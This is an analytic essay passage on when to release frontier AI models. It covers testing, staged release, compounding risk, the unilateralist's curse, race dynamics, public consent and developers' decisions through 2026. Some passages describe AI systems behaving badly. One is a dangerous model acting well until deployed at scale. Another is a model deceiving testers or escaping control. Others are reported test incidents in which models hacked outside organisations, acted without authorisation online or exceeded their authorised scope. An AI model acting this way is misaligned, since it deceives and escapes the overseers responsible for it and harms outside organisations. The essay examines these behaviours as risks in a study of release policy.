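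He adds tests to the same model. The starting risk is one of seven values from 1% to 99%, and the developer considers each equally likely. The developer runs a test each time safety work cuts the risk by another fifth, and the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. A system with an 80% risk usually fails, but one with a 20% risk passes four times out of five, so the tests are good only at finding the riskiest systems.

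The best plan is then a rule for responding to test results rather than a fixed launch date. In one scenario, tests lengthen the average wait from 1.5 to 3 years and lower the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another, they shorten the wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years, but the average risk rises from 15.4% to 16.9%. Tests raise expected value in both scenarios, by 1.7% and about 3% respectively. Testing can bring a launch forward because a developer who would otherwise have waited six years as a precaution can launch sooner if the tests keep finding no problems.

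A pause can also go wrong in ways that these models leave out. If it comes too early and nothing seems to result, people may refuse to pause later, when it would help more. Computer hardware may keep improving during the pause, so AI may jump ahead suddenly when it ends. A temporary pause may also become permanent. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer at the edge of cold water who keeps deciding to go in a little later. If the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, each new group may have its own reason to delay the launch again.

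Safety research needs resources as well as time. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a laboratory that, at full speed, gives 50% of its computing power to research on stronger models, 5% to safety research and 45% to paying customers. The most advanced stage of development then takes 18 months. Moving computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early on, lowers the probability that this stage ends in catastrophe from 75% to 51% in the more pessimistic version of the model, and from 25% to 14% in a less pessimistic one. It doesn't delay any new capability, but customers lose the equivalent of about two months of service. The probabilities are assumptions, not forecasts, but they illustrate how a developer can gain some safety by giving up revenue as well as by waiting.

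Gan also distinguishes two kinds of risk. State risk builds up for as long as a system of a given ability is in use, because each month brings new chances for misuse or loss of control. Step risk comes with each increase in ability, however long the increase takes. Going more slowly adds state risk and doesn't reduce step risk, unless people use the extra time to learn how to make the systems safer.

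### Opening in stages

With a staged release, the owner doesn't have to choose between waiting and opening, since the first users get the benefits while their experience provides evidence. Whether a developer should then move slower or faster depends on where the evidence comes from. In work that Gan summarises, Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman (2024) find that society should adopt a technology gradually when it learns about the risks over time, while Joshua Gans (2025) finds that learning by using the technology generally favours faster adoption. Acemoglu and Lensman's result is close to Arrow and Fisher's, since each early adoption risks a loss that a short wait might have prevented. They also find that a technology that raises productivity faster may call for slower adoption if the damage it could do grows with its productivity. In another model that Gan cites, by Andrew Koh and Sivakorn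 Sanguanmoo (2026), a firm can learn both by waiting and by doing, and the resulting speed limit changes as the evidence comes in.

A limited release works as a test if a dangerous model is likely to do some small, visible harm before it does a large one. Suppose that 80% of dangerous models would do such a small harm during the trial, and that 10% of safe ones would cause a scare for unrelated reasons. A trial without trouble then lowers the probability that the model is dangerous from 10% to 2.4%, as in the worked example. Unlike a laboratory test, a trial release also provides some of the benefit while it runs.

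Rare harms are harder to find in a trial. If 10,000 trial conversations pass without a serious incident, a developer can be 95% confident that incidents happen in fewer than about three conversations in 10,000. A service that handles a million conversations a day could still have up to 300 incidents a day. The trial shows only that the rate is low enough for a somewhat larger group of users, which favors many small steps over a single trial followed by general release.

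The first users are rarely typical, either. A developer that picks established companies as early partners learns how a model behaves with people who have contracts and reputations to protect. This is poor evidence of what happens when someone who wants to make a weapon gets access.

A small trial cannot reveal a catastrophe that happens only at full scale. A model might do damage only when it runs in millions of places at once, or when governments and banks have come to depend on it. A model waiting for that point would have a reason to behave well until then. If both safe and dangerous models are certain to behave well in the trial, a perfect record does not change the probability that the model is dangerous. The record may even do harm, because people who see a year without trouble are likely to become overconfident. To guard against this kind of danger, a developer needs evidence from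 inside the model, or limits on what the model can reach, rather than a longer trial.

Staging also depends on the developer being able to stop after the first bad sign, which is possible with hosted access but not with open weights. A developer can still run a hosted trial before publishing the weights, but the trial is weaker evidence about the published model than it seems. During the trial, the model has safeguards and a company watching for misuse, and the published model may soon have neither. To learn in advance what the model can do without safeguards, the developer would have to try removing them itself and test the result.

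### When a later release adds risk

In most of the reasoning so far, delay postpones the benefits but is safe. *Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay from a newsletter on the future of AI, argues that withholding a model from the public can make a catastrophe more likely if the company keeps using it internally.

The essay is mainly about AI systems that take control, either for their own goals or on behalf of a small group of people. A company first gives a new model to its own staff, who use it to build the next one. Once a model does most of that research, its aims largely determine the aims of its successors. By the time a model able to take over is considered for public release, the decision that mattered has already been made. The model might appear safe to its testers, outmanoeuvre anyone trying to restrain it, or escape, so public release is too late for the main safety check.

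Delay also widens the gap between what the company has and what everyone else knows about. Outside researchers can't study the strongest systems, officials and voters underestimate what is coming, and a few people have abilities that nobody else can match. When the model comes out, society has to adjust to a large jump instead of several small ones. Access for selected partners would help with some of this, though the essay's guess is that it would miss most of the benefits of public release. It tentatively recommends that companies not delay public release unless they also slow development and internal use. For models close to automating AI research, it favors public release before companies use them for that research.

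The essay concedes that holding back a model when it first carries a real risk of catastrophic misuse probably makes the world safer in the short term. It describes the effect over one to five years as unclear, since wider access also helps defenders and regular releases help people understand the dangers. According to the essay, the most likely major drawback of early release is that rivals can use the model to speed up their own research, or train on its answers, which shortens the time left for safety work.

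The argument about where to put the check is convincing for the danger of an AI takeover. It supports checking models earlier at least as well as it supports releasing them earlier, because a model too dangerous for the public may also be too dangerous to put in charge of building its successor. The argument is much weaker for misuse. A model that could guide an amateur through making a pathogen does no such harm while only a few careful researchers can use it, but once it is public, one user among millions would be enough to cause that harm. How much delaying release helps therefore depends on which of these dangers the model is closer to causing. The benefits the essay wants from release, such as public awareness and stronger defences, come mostly from letting people use a model, so hosted access can provide them while leaving the developer able to shut the service down.

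## Repeated releases and many developers

A developer that releases one model usually releases another, and its rivals do the same. A risk that might be reasonable to take once can therefore be a bad one to take repeatedly.

### A small risk taken many times

If each release independently carries a 2% risk of ending the world, humanity survives n releases with probability 0.98^n. That probability drops below 50% at the 35th release and is 13% after the 100th. This is why Häggström warns against applying Aaronson's Faust parameter of 2% to each new model. To keep the total risk of 35 releases at 2%, each could carry a risk of only about 0.06%.

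Maximizing expected value can justify every release in a series that will almost certainly end up killing everyone. Suppose each safe release makes the world 3% better, and each release has a 2% chance of catastrophe that leaves nothing of value. Each release then multiplies the world's expected value by 1.03 × 0.98, or about 1.009. A world worth 100 has an expected value of 139 after 35 releases, from a 49% chance of a world worth 281 and a 51% chance of nothing. After 228 releases, the expected value is 844, but the chance of survival is below 1%. Someone who follows the rule still approves each release, much like the dying person who accepts all the devil's tickets.

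This happens only if the gains keep compounding. If each safe release instead adds a fixed 3 units, the world has more to lose each time, and the break-even risk falls from 2.9% at the first release to just under 2% at the seventeenth, so the best policy is to stop after sixteen. Those sixteen releases raise the expected value from 100 to 107 but carry a 28% cumulative chance of catastrophe.

There is a general condition for surviving an endless series. Let p₁ be the risk of the first release, p₂ the risk of the second if the first was safe, and so on. The chance of surviving them all is

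(1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × (1 − p₃) × …

If no single release is certain to be fatal, this product stays above zero exactly when the sum p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + … is finite. The risks therefore have to shrink fast enough to keep that sum finite.

| Risk of each release | Survival after 35 releases | After 1,000 | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% every time | 49% | About 1 in 600 million | 0 |
| 2% divided by the number of the release | 92% | 86% | 0 |
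| 2% at first, falling by a tenth each time | 82% | 82% | 82% |
| 2% at first, halving each time | 96% | 96% | 96% |

In the second row the risk falls towards zero, but the sum still grows without limit, so extinction is eventually certain. However, it would take about 600 trillion releases for the chance of survival to fall below one half. Over 35 releases, this pattern is safer than the one in the third row, even though the third row passes the long-run test. The practical risk depends on how large the sum gets over the releases that people will actually make.

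*On extinction risk over time and AI* compares repeatedly accepting extinction risks to playing a hundred rounds of Russian roulette for a million dollars a round. With a six-chamber revolver spun before each shot, the player has about one chance in 80 million of collecting all the money. This comparison assumes that every round is equally dangerous, which may not hold for AI. One commenter replies that a successful AGI would offer the prospect of robust safety and an end to the repeated gambles. The series would then be short, provided the first such system could stop anyone from building a dangerous one later.

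Dividing a total allowance of risk among releases would also limit the series, but someone would have to track the total across all developers.

### Safe releases as evidence

The 35-release figure is based on the assumption that a safe release is no evidence about whether the next one will be safe. That assumption is false if models share their faults.

Suppose there is a 90% chance that the current way of building models is sound, in which case no release will cause a catastrophe, and a 10% chance that it is flawed, in which case every release carries a 20% risk. The first release again has a risk of 2%. After ten safe releases, the probability that the method is flawed has dropped from 10% to about 1.2%, and the risk of the eleventh release is only 0.24%. However many releases follow, the chance of surviving them all never falls below 90%. That is far better than 49%, but the total risk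 can still approach 10%, five times the risk of the first release.

This calculation treats every release as a repeat of the same test. In *Principles for the AGI Race*, Saunders, who spent three years on OpenAI's alignment teams, instead predicts that companies will face a series of risky decisions as capability rises, each time "rolling the dice" on whether a system has crossed the threshold where it becomes dangerous. Suppose such a threshold exists and is equally likely to lie at any of the next 50 releases. The first release again has a 2% risk. If it goes well, the threshold must lie at one of the other 49, so the second is slightly riskier. After 35 safe releases, 15 remain, and the risk of the next is one in 15, or 6.7%.

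The same clean record lowers the risk in one example and raises it in the other, and which example is closer to the truth depends on the danger. Past releases are decent evidence about the misuse of abilities that models already have, because millions of people have had the chance to misuse them, but poor evidence about a takeover that would need an ability no released model has had. A developer can also learn more from how its models behaved than from the fact that no catastrophe has happened. For example, a model's failed attempt to get around its controls is a warning, even though its release counts as safe.

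Saunders thinks even a one-in-1,000 chance of doom would probably have been too much for the first atomic test. If each release carried an independent risk of that size, the chance of surviving them all would fall below one half at the 693rd release. If the threshold example is closer to the truth, we can't assume that a low risk estimate for today's model applies to the next one.

### The Kelly rule

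Scott Alexander uses a gambling example to argue against staking everything on AI. A player starts with $1,000 and can bet any amount, once a day, on a coin flip that pays double or nothing. She is slightly psychic, so she guesses right 75% of the time. If she bets all her money every day, after five flips she has about $7,600 on average, but a 76% chance of being broke. After 50 flips, she has about one chance in 1.8 million of having any money left.

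The Kelly rule tells her to bet the fraction f of her money that makes it grow fastest over a long series. Each win multiplies her money by 1 + f and each loss by 1 − f, so the rule picks the f that maximises

0.75 × ln(1 + f) + 0.25 × ln(1 − f).

The answer is one half. If she bets half each time and wins 37 of 50 flips, about as many as she should expect, she ends with about $400,000. If she bets 90% each time, she loses money in the long run, even though every bet is in her favour. As f approaches 1, the second term falls towards minus infinity, so a player following the rule never stakes everything unless she is certain to win.

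Alexander was answering Aaronson, who had pointed out that campaigners against nuclear power were sure they were saving the world but helped to keep it burning fossil fuels. Alexander agrees about nuclear power. He thinks science and technology are excellent bets, and that clean energy would have been worth a few more accidents like Chernobyl. Leaded petrol and thalidomide were losing bets, but society mostly recovered from them. A technology that could destroy the world is different because society could not recover from losing that bet. If people try ten technologies like nuclear power, each with even odds of going well, some people die in accidents and the rest live well. If they try ten like AI at the same odds, the chance that anyone survives is one in 1,024.

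The even odds are only an illustration, and most published estimates for AI are lower. More fundamentally, Kelly's rule is what expected value recommends to somebody for whom each doubling of her money is worth the same, so it isn't a correction to expected value. A player who valued every dollar equally should bet everything, every time. The argument therefore works only if there is some reason to value civilisation's fortunes on a logarithmic scale. On that scale losing everything is infinitely bad, which would forbid any risk of extinction, as Taleb's ruin rule does. Alexander doesn't go that far. He accepts that the first vaccination carried some minuscule risk of a world-ending pathogen, and he finds the idea of never trying AI depressing.

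The player can also choose how much to stake, and whatever she holds back is safe. A civilisation that declines to build AI is not safe in the same way, because it still faces nuclear war and engineered pandemics. Some AI projects are small bets, such as a chess program, which can fail without hurting anybody. The rule favours continuing these as long as they bring benefits. But with a system that could kill everyone, the stake is always everything, so people can change only the odds and the number of times they play.

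Taleb's distinction between harm and ruin is the part of the analogy that still holds. But AI is worse in one respect, because a gambler can protect her money by leaving the casino, while a cautious AI developer who holds back may still be exposed to ruin by another developer's release.

### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that this can go wrong even if all the players have good intentions. Suppose N developers can each open the same box, and each will do so only if she thinks it would benefit humanity. The box has a true value V*, which nobody knows. Each developer's estimate is V* plus a random error, and F(x) is the probability that an error is below x. If V* is negative, one developer wrongly opens the box with probability

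p = 1 − F(−V*),

and at least one of them does so with probability

1 − (1 − p)^N.

Let V* be −1, and let the errors follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 1. A developer opens the box only if her error is above +1, which happens 16% of the time. The probability that all five hold back is 0.84^5, or 42%, so at least one of them opens it 58% of the time. With ten developers, this rises to 82%. The box is opened whenever the most optimistic developer decides to open it, even though no developer in the model is greedy or biased.

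In the running example, opening is worthwhile if the risk is below one in three. If the true risk is 40% and developers' estimates of it have a standard deviation of 6.7 percentage points, each developer again has a 16% chance of estimating a risk below that limit.

The problem is the rule for combining judgments, and a different rule gives very different results. For five developers, the model implies the following.

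| Who decides | Opens a bad box (V* = −1) | Opens a good box (V* = +1) |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the five | 58% | Almost 100% |
| One chosen in advance | 16% | 84% |
| A majority vote | 3% | 97% |
| All five, averaging their estimates | 1% | 99% |
| All five, each with a veto | 0.01% | 42% |

If any one person can veto a release, the most pessimistic person decides for everybody, which is the unilateralist's curse in reverse. Bostrom and colleagues cite the Norse god Baldr, who would have been allowed to leave the underworld if everything, alive or dead, had wept for him, but one giantess refused.

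A general remedy is the principle of conformity, under which people in this position become less willing to act (or to veto) alone, by enough to cancel the bias. One way to do this is for the developers to share their data and reasoning, though this takes time, may not end the disagreement, and is impossible if the information itself is dangerous. Another is for each developer to consider privately what it would mean to be the one who acts. If she opens the box and nobody else would have, her estimate was the highest and probably too high, so she should open it only if her estimate exceeds zero by some margin. In one version of the model, the best margin is 0.54 for two developers and 1 for four. With four developers and a margin of 1, the chance that somebody opens the bad box falls from 50% to 9%, while the chance that somebody opens a box worth +1 is still 94%.

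The third way changes what people do without changing their opinions. They can follow existing law, hold a vote, or act only if they think a vote would go their way. American microbiologists did something like this in 1974, when they stopped certain experiments with recombinant DNA until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975 could agree on guidelines. National law helps less with AI, since each country that allows release becomes one of the N.

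A vote also needs an electorate. The companies able to build frontier models would be an unrepresentative one, because people who thought such models too dangerous mostly didn't found companies to build them. Bostrom and colleagues raise this problem, and also consider an act that two out of three agents capable of it favour but millions of affected people oppose. They leave open who should vote.

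The curse is strongest when developers' errors are independent, but AI developers read the same research and test similar systems, so they are likely to share some errors. In the example above, the true figure therefore lies between 16%, if all five developers make the same error, and 58%, if their errors are independent. The model also leaves out developers' commercial reasons to release, which raise the risk. It fits open weights most closely, since one publication gives everyone the model, and hosted access less closely, since the developer can still withdraw the service.

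*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues against the principle of conformity by pointing out that Bostrom and colleagues, who proposed it, admit that history doesn't clearly support it. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how hopeless the American position in Vietnam was, and most of his colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against the leak. Much scientific progress came from people their contemporaries wanted to stop. Bostrom and colleagues answer that successes may be more memorable, and that past societies may have been so hostile to dissent that the curse pushed them towards the right balance. They also give counterexamples, such as Thomas Austin, who released a few rabbits in Australia in 1859 because he thought they could do little harm.

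The historical objection seems right about most things people do alone. It is weaker for box cases, because good average results from acts society could survive are weak evidence about acts it couldn't survive.

### "If we don't, someone worse will"

The physicist Joseph Rotblat realised in 1939 that uranium might produce a chain reaction, and at first decided to tell nobody. He changed his mind when war broke out, because the Germans were probably working on a bomb too. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat. AI developers now make the same argument about their rivals. This may explain why, as Growiec and Prettner note, the heads of AI companies continue at full speed despite their own high estimates of the risk.

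Suppose a careful developer's model carries a 10% risk of catastrophe and a careless rival's carries 15%. If the careful release would keep the rival from ever releasing, it lowers the total risk as long as the rival was otherwise more than two-thirds likely to release. If the rival releases anyway and the two risks are independent, the chance of catastrophe is 23.5%, up from 15% with the rival's model alone. The careful developer's release therefore reduces the risk only if it stops the rival's release or makes the rival's model safer.

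By releasing a model, a company at the frontier may be able to win over customers, set an example that regulators copy, or build defences. People who argue for a release on the grounds that a rival will release anyway often don't say whether that particular release would achieve any of this. If a rival is certain to offer a similar model in three months, the release is also worth less, because the public would lose only three months of benefits by waiting.

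Saunders defines racing as doing something that would be bad for others on its own, and justifying it because it is better that you win than that somebody else does. He doesn't reject it in every case, but he wants racers to meet conditions that AI companies rarely discuss:

- They should write down in advance what would make them stop, such as a large lead. Stopping need not mean closing the company, which could turn to making existing models more reliable.
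- They should find out how close the race is. A competitor who has kept up by copying may be unable to overtake, and a race with China calls for real information on Chinese data centres rather than a guess that China might be frightening.
- They should weigh how much worse the rival's victory would be against the danger that racing adds. Saunders is afraid of an authoritarian state with this technology, but more afraid of both sides cutting corners.
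- They should seriously try something else first, for instance negotiation or hiring away the rival's scientists.

Einstein, who had written to Roosevelt to warn that a bomb was possible, later said he would have done nothing if he had known the Germans would fail to build one. The fear of a German bomb was reasonable given the evidence in 1939. The mistake was to continue the project after that reason for it had gone.

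Acting on the argument also helps make its premise true. Suppose two developers each put their own risk at 10% and the other's at 15%. At most one of them can be right about who is safer. Another year's work would halve both risks, and both would prefer that both wait. But each expects the other to go ahead, so neither waits, and both expectations prove correct. Häggström compares this to always defecting in a prisoner's dilemma, and the industry's history gives him some support. As he tells it, DeepMind's founders wanted to build superintelligence for everyone's benefit, OpenAI's founders didn't trust DeepMind, and the founders of Anthropic and then xAI didn't trust OpenAI. Each new company seemed reasonable to its founders, but together they increased the number of developers.

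Häggström also argues that China's leaders are unlikely to be keener than American ones to destroy the world. This is fair as far as extinction goes, since neither government gains from it, but it doesn't address the fear that a rival state might succeed and use AI to dominate everyone else. A single company can honestly make only a narrower argument than the usual one. As a commenter on *On extinction risk over time and AI* points out, one laboratory has little power to pause AI globally unless it helps coordinate everyone capable of building it, and many arguments stop at that point because coordination looks infeasible. This limited power is a reason to work on coordination, and becomes a reason to race only once serious attempts at coordination have failed.

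### Whose consent

Most of the people at risk are not in the race. Sven Ove Hansson objects that giving each of them a veto would block almost any project. Even if only one person in a hundred million used it, about 80 people would veto the project. Vetoes also favour whichever option counts as doing nothing. If sick people who might benefit from the technology could veto delay as well, both release and delay would be blocked.

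Häggström therefore looks to collective consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. He points out that even AI that threatens nobody's survival would upend the labour market and much else, so voters would still have a lot to decide. Saunders asks developers to seek the broadest and most legitimate authority that circumstances allow. At a minimum, he wants someone without money or power at stake to take part in the decision, because people who have spent years building something and making it safe find it hard to think clearly about how it might fail. If the danger is global, he would involve people outside the United States. He accepts that secrecy sometimes prevents this, but he wants developers who invoke it to identify a specific threat rather than a general fear of leaks.

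Anyone seeking collective consent has to decide what people are being asked to accept. A majority that accepts a 2% risk for one model hasn't agreed to take it 35 times, so it makes more sense to ask about the total risk over a period of years. They also have to decide what counts as informed consent. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience before and after a Harvard talk by Nate Soares, co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The event lasted about an hour and included a moderated conversation with counterarguments. Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the median estimate of the risk of extinction or severe disempowerment from unimpeded AI development rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band. Of the fifteen who knew only a little about the subject beforehand, nine raised their estimates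 and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them.

The audience had chosen to come to a talk with that title, the speaker helped run the study, and some people may have felt they ought to be persuaded. Even so, if newcomers' estimates move that far in an evening, that is a problem for informed consent, because whoever gives the briefing may largely determine the answer. A fairer test would choose a group at random and have half of them hear a sceptic first.

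Opinion polls reach more typical people, but mostly on other questions. The research firm Public First questioned 2,064 American adults for Politico in September 2026, shortly after the heads of several AI companies called for slower development. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Forty-eight percent supported a pause in development, and 31% wanted it to continue. The Turkish newspaper Cumhuriyet's *ABD'liler yapay zekanın günün birinde insanlığı yok edebileceğini düşünüyor* adds that about half believed AI executives were sincere in warning of extinction, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing.

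One question in that poll comes close to the race argument. According to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026), 43% would accept the United States falling behind other countries to make AI safer, and 37% would take the risk in order to lead. Other polls that month had similar results. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 73% concerned about a possible threat to human survival and 86% in favour of independent safety standards, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

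None of these figures is a limit on acceptable risk. In the Politico poll, 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity and 48% wanted a pause, so at least 15% saw that risk but didn't choose a pause. Some of them were undecided, and others may think the benefits are worth the risk or that a pause wouldn't work, but the answers don't show their reasons.

A survey to measure the limit would have to specify what people would gain and how soon, what counts as catastrophe, what period the risk covers, and what happens if they refuse. Researchers could then give different respondents different probabilities of catastrophe, such as 0.01%, 1% and 10%, and find where support drops below half. They would need to run the survey in many countries, because Americans are only about 4% of the people who would bear the risk. If Jones is right that the poor have more reason to gamble than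 the rich, the limit may be much higher in Lagos than in Boston.

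## How AI developers have decided

No electorate has yet set a limit on the risk from AI, and the companies that build frontier models have mostly decided for themselves when to release them. They ask whether a model has some dangerous ability and, if it does, whether their safeguards are good enough, but they rarely estimate the chance of a catastrophe.

### Early decisions to hold a model back

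In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue a passage of text, but published only a small version of it. The company feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse. It had samples of what the model could write, but no record of anyone misusing it. OpenAI then published larger versions in stages, and in November it released the full model, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then two outside researchers had already trained and published their own version. Nine months without clear misuse were decent evidence about GPT-2's risks, but hardly any evidence about the risks of the far stronger models that came later.

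Anthropic finished training the first Claude in the summer of 2022 but kept it in internal testing. According to TIME's *Inside Anthropic*, Dario Amodei thought the chatbot was far more powerful than anything he had seen, and he worried that releasing it would set off a race to build bigger and more dangerous systems. About three months later OpenAI launched ChatGPT and the race began anyway, so holding back one model among several delayed it by a few months at most. The decision probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. Amodei later said he suspected it was right but that it was "not totally clear-cut".

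When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, its safety claims were mostly comparisons. It said it had spent six months making the model safer, and that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than its predecessor to answer requests for forbidden content. That figure shows which model behaves better, but not how likely either is to contribute to a disaster. Outside testers examined that risk more directly by checking whether GPT-4 could gather resources and copy itself without help, and found that it could not do so effectively.

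In February 2025 Anthropic's safety staff warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was about to come out, might help people make biological weapons. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which relays Bloomberg's reporting, describes him as under pressure because rivals were hurrying out their own models and he was closing an investment round that valued the company at more than $61 billion. He ordered thorough tests anyway. After almost a week the team concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared, and Anthropic released it slightly late. No serious harm had followed by that June.

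This is close to the ideal case for delaying an irreversible act to gather information, because the test caused only a short delay and a bad result could have changed the decision. But it gives little evidence of what Anthropic would have done after a bad result. Amodei called even this delay painful, and a model that failed its tests might have needed months of work.

### What the companies' frameworks measure

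Anthropic based that decision on its Responsible Scaling Policy, the best-known example of a company safety framework. The first version defined AI Safety Levels, which matched levels of capability with the safeguards each would require, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. According to Infobae, a level 2 model can give instructions for making biological weapons, but not reliably or in more detail than an internet search. A level 3 model could substantially help someone with basic technical knowledge to make or use them. Anthropic's rules required the company to protect a level 3 model's code more strongly and block dangerous answers. If the company could not do this at once, it had to weaken the model or postpone the release.

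Capability thresholds are attractive because people can test them. A biologist can judge whether a model gives a correct laboratory procedure, but nobody can observe a one-in-10,000 chance of a pandemic. However, thresholds don't measure how much danger remains once safeguards are in place.

Suppose a model without safeguards has a 1% chance per year of helping someone start a pandemic. A company willing to accept a 0.1% risk needs safeguards that cut the danger tenfold, while one willing to accept 0.01% needs them to cut it a hundredfold. If a policy asks only for "adequate" safeguards, both companies could say they had followed it, although one accepts ten times as much risk as the other.

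Anthropic originally promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. It dropped the unconditional promise in version 3.0 of the policy, released on 24 February 2026, and now makes the race argument there. According to GovAI, the company's main reason for the change is that the risk of catastrophe depends on what every frontier developer does, so a company that slowed down alone would fall behind without making the world safe.

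*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a forum post on the policy's aims, defends voluntary commitments that a company might later change. It argues that governments will find it easier to require a safeguard if many developers adopt it, or just agree that it matters, even if no company has bound itself absolutely. That seems right for routine practices such as testing, but it is less convincing for a promise to pause. Such a promise matters only when pausing would hurt the company, which is also when the company will be most tempted to revise it.

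OpenAI now divides its safeguards by stage. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes plans to contain models in isolated computing environments during research, test their alignment and monitor them closely once staff use them, and protect against misuse at scale once outsiders do. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published that September, says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, the evidence-based argument about risk that aviation and nuclear power require. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and doubts that anyone can yet make such arguments as rigorous for AI, because new and complex behaviour appears at each level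 of capability.

Requiring developers to write a safety case would put the burden of proof on them, as the Wingspread participants wanted, but would leave the standard of proof undefined. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, its 30 November proposal for shared industry standards, ties safeguards to capability thresholds but does not specify an acceptable probability of catastrophe.

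Regulators have not set a threshold for acceptable risk in the main laws on the subject. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. It covers any "foreseeable and material" risk of such an incident but does not specify how large a risk must be to count as material. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers are expected to define and justify their own criteria for acceptable risk.

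A risk threshold might require that a model not raise the likelihood of a given amount of damage from cybercrime by more than a stated number of percentage points. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) consider such thresholds more principled than capability thresholds but much harder to evaluate. They therefore recommend that companies first decide how much risk they will accept, use that to set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. They think regulators are ultimately the most legitimate people to choose the risk thresholds.

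The proposal would at least reveal disagreements that words like "adequate" hide. It would not give AI the precision of aviation, where regulators accept a catastrophic type of failure only if it is expected no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Aircraft engineers can estimate such rates from long records of how parts fail, which don't exist for AI.

### Mythos and Astra

In early April 2026, Anthropic said that it would not release Claude Mythos, a model with unusual ability in cybersecurity, to the public. Its reason was that a model that finds flaws in software can help people break in as well as help people repair it. The company kept the preview version restricted. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amodei's later statement that Anthropic held Mythos back for four months and also turned away companies controlled by China.

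Restricting the model created a further problem, because attackers had reason to steal it. Gizmodo reports that in early April Anthropic began moving employees, including about 150 product engineers, to work on security, reliability and privacy. Anthropic had decided that its exposure was growing faster than its defences. The company described Mythos as capable enough to be a target for well-resourced attackers. Its own use of autonomous agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks without step-by-step instructions, had also outgrown its access controls and monitoring.

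Nobody knows how many attacks the four-month restriction prevented, because we can't observe what would have happened if Anthropic had released Mythos at once. The restriction didn't stop Anthropic's models from causing harm during tests. On 30 July the company announced that it had reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs and found that Claude had hacked three outside organisations. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) explains that the models were deliberately run without their normal cyber safeguards, and that in one case an outside company's misconfigured test environment let them reach the internet. The UK's AI Security Institute separately reported that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of its tests.

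Because safeguards were missing, these incidents are stronger evidence about the risks of testing than about the product customers use. Developers have to switch safeguards off to find out what a model can do at its worst, so a test can expose outsiders to a danger that the released product would not.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra but restricted its advanced cyber abilities. In *Path to Astra* (2026), the company named it as its first model to reach "critical", the top level for cybersecurity in its own framework. It began releasing the model two days later, on 3 September. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and only a small group of testers has the full abilities. OpenAI therefore responded to the top threshold by adding safeguards rather than withholding the model, and most of the benefits could still reach users.

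This is a sensible compromise as long as the restriction holds. The dangerous ability is still in the model, so a user who gets past the refusals can use it. When OpenAI hosts the model, it can respond by fixing the weakness or suspending the user.

A few weeks later OpenAI faced a problem that it could not solve by restricting one function. It halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September after its own researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. OpenAI said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) cited a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in those tests.

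The two Astra decisions differ because they respond to different dangers. A developer worried that criminals will ask for help with hacking can refuse those requests and serve everyone else. But a model that exceeds its instructions may cause trouble in any task, including a harmless one for an honest customer, so holding back the whole model makes more sense than blocking part of it.

The evidence about GPT-6.1 Astra was also better than a general fear of powerful AI, because staff had seen the behaviour that worried them in the model itself. OpenAI later said that its pause in September had put it at a real disadvantage to competitors, which is some evidence that it was sincere. But that doesn't establish what behaviour would be good enough for release.

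### Anthropic's pause of 30 November

Two months later Amodei announced several delays at Anthropic and called for laws that would apply similar discipline to everyone. In September he had argued, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), that AI was advancing so fast that developers had to slow its progress to let safety work keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) described what Anthropic was doing about it.

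Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models after finding that its misuse classifiers, the programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers, were below the standard it thought more capable models required. The pause has no fixed end and lasts until Anthropic improves the classifiers. The company also delayed giving its staff full use of one frontier model while it tested the model further and strengthened its monitoring. Separately, it delayed the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by six weeks, from November to January. Some coverage confused this delay with the pause on releases.

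A simple example shows why more capable models need a higher standard. Suppose a classifier misses one dangerous request in 1,000. Someone who can rephrase the request 1,000 times, with the same chance of success each time, has a 63% chance of getting an answer. If the model is weak, the answer may be no more useful than a web search, so the failure hardly matters. If the model could guide an amateur through a biological attack, a single failure might be disastrous. A developer can improve the odds by banning users after a few suspicious attempts, but the classifier still needs to be much better than the one for the weaker model.

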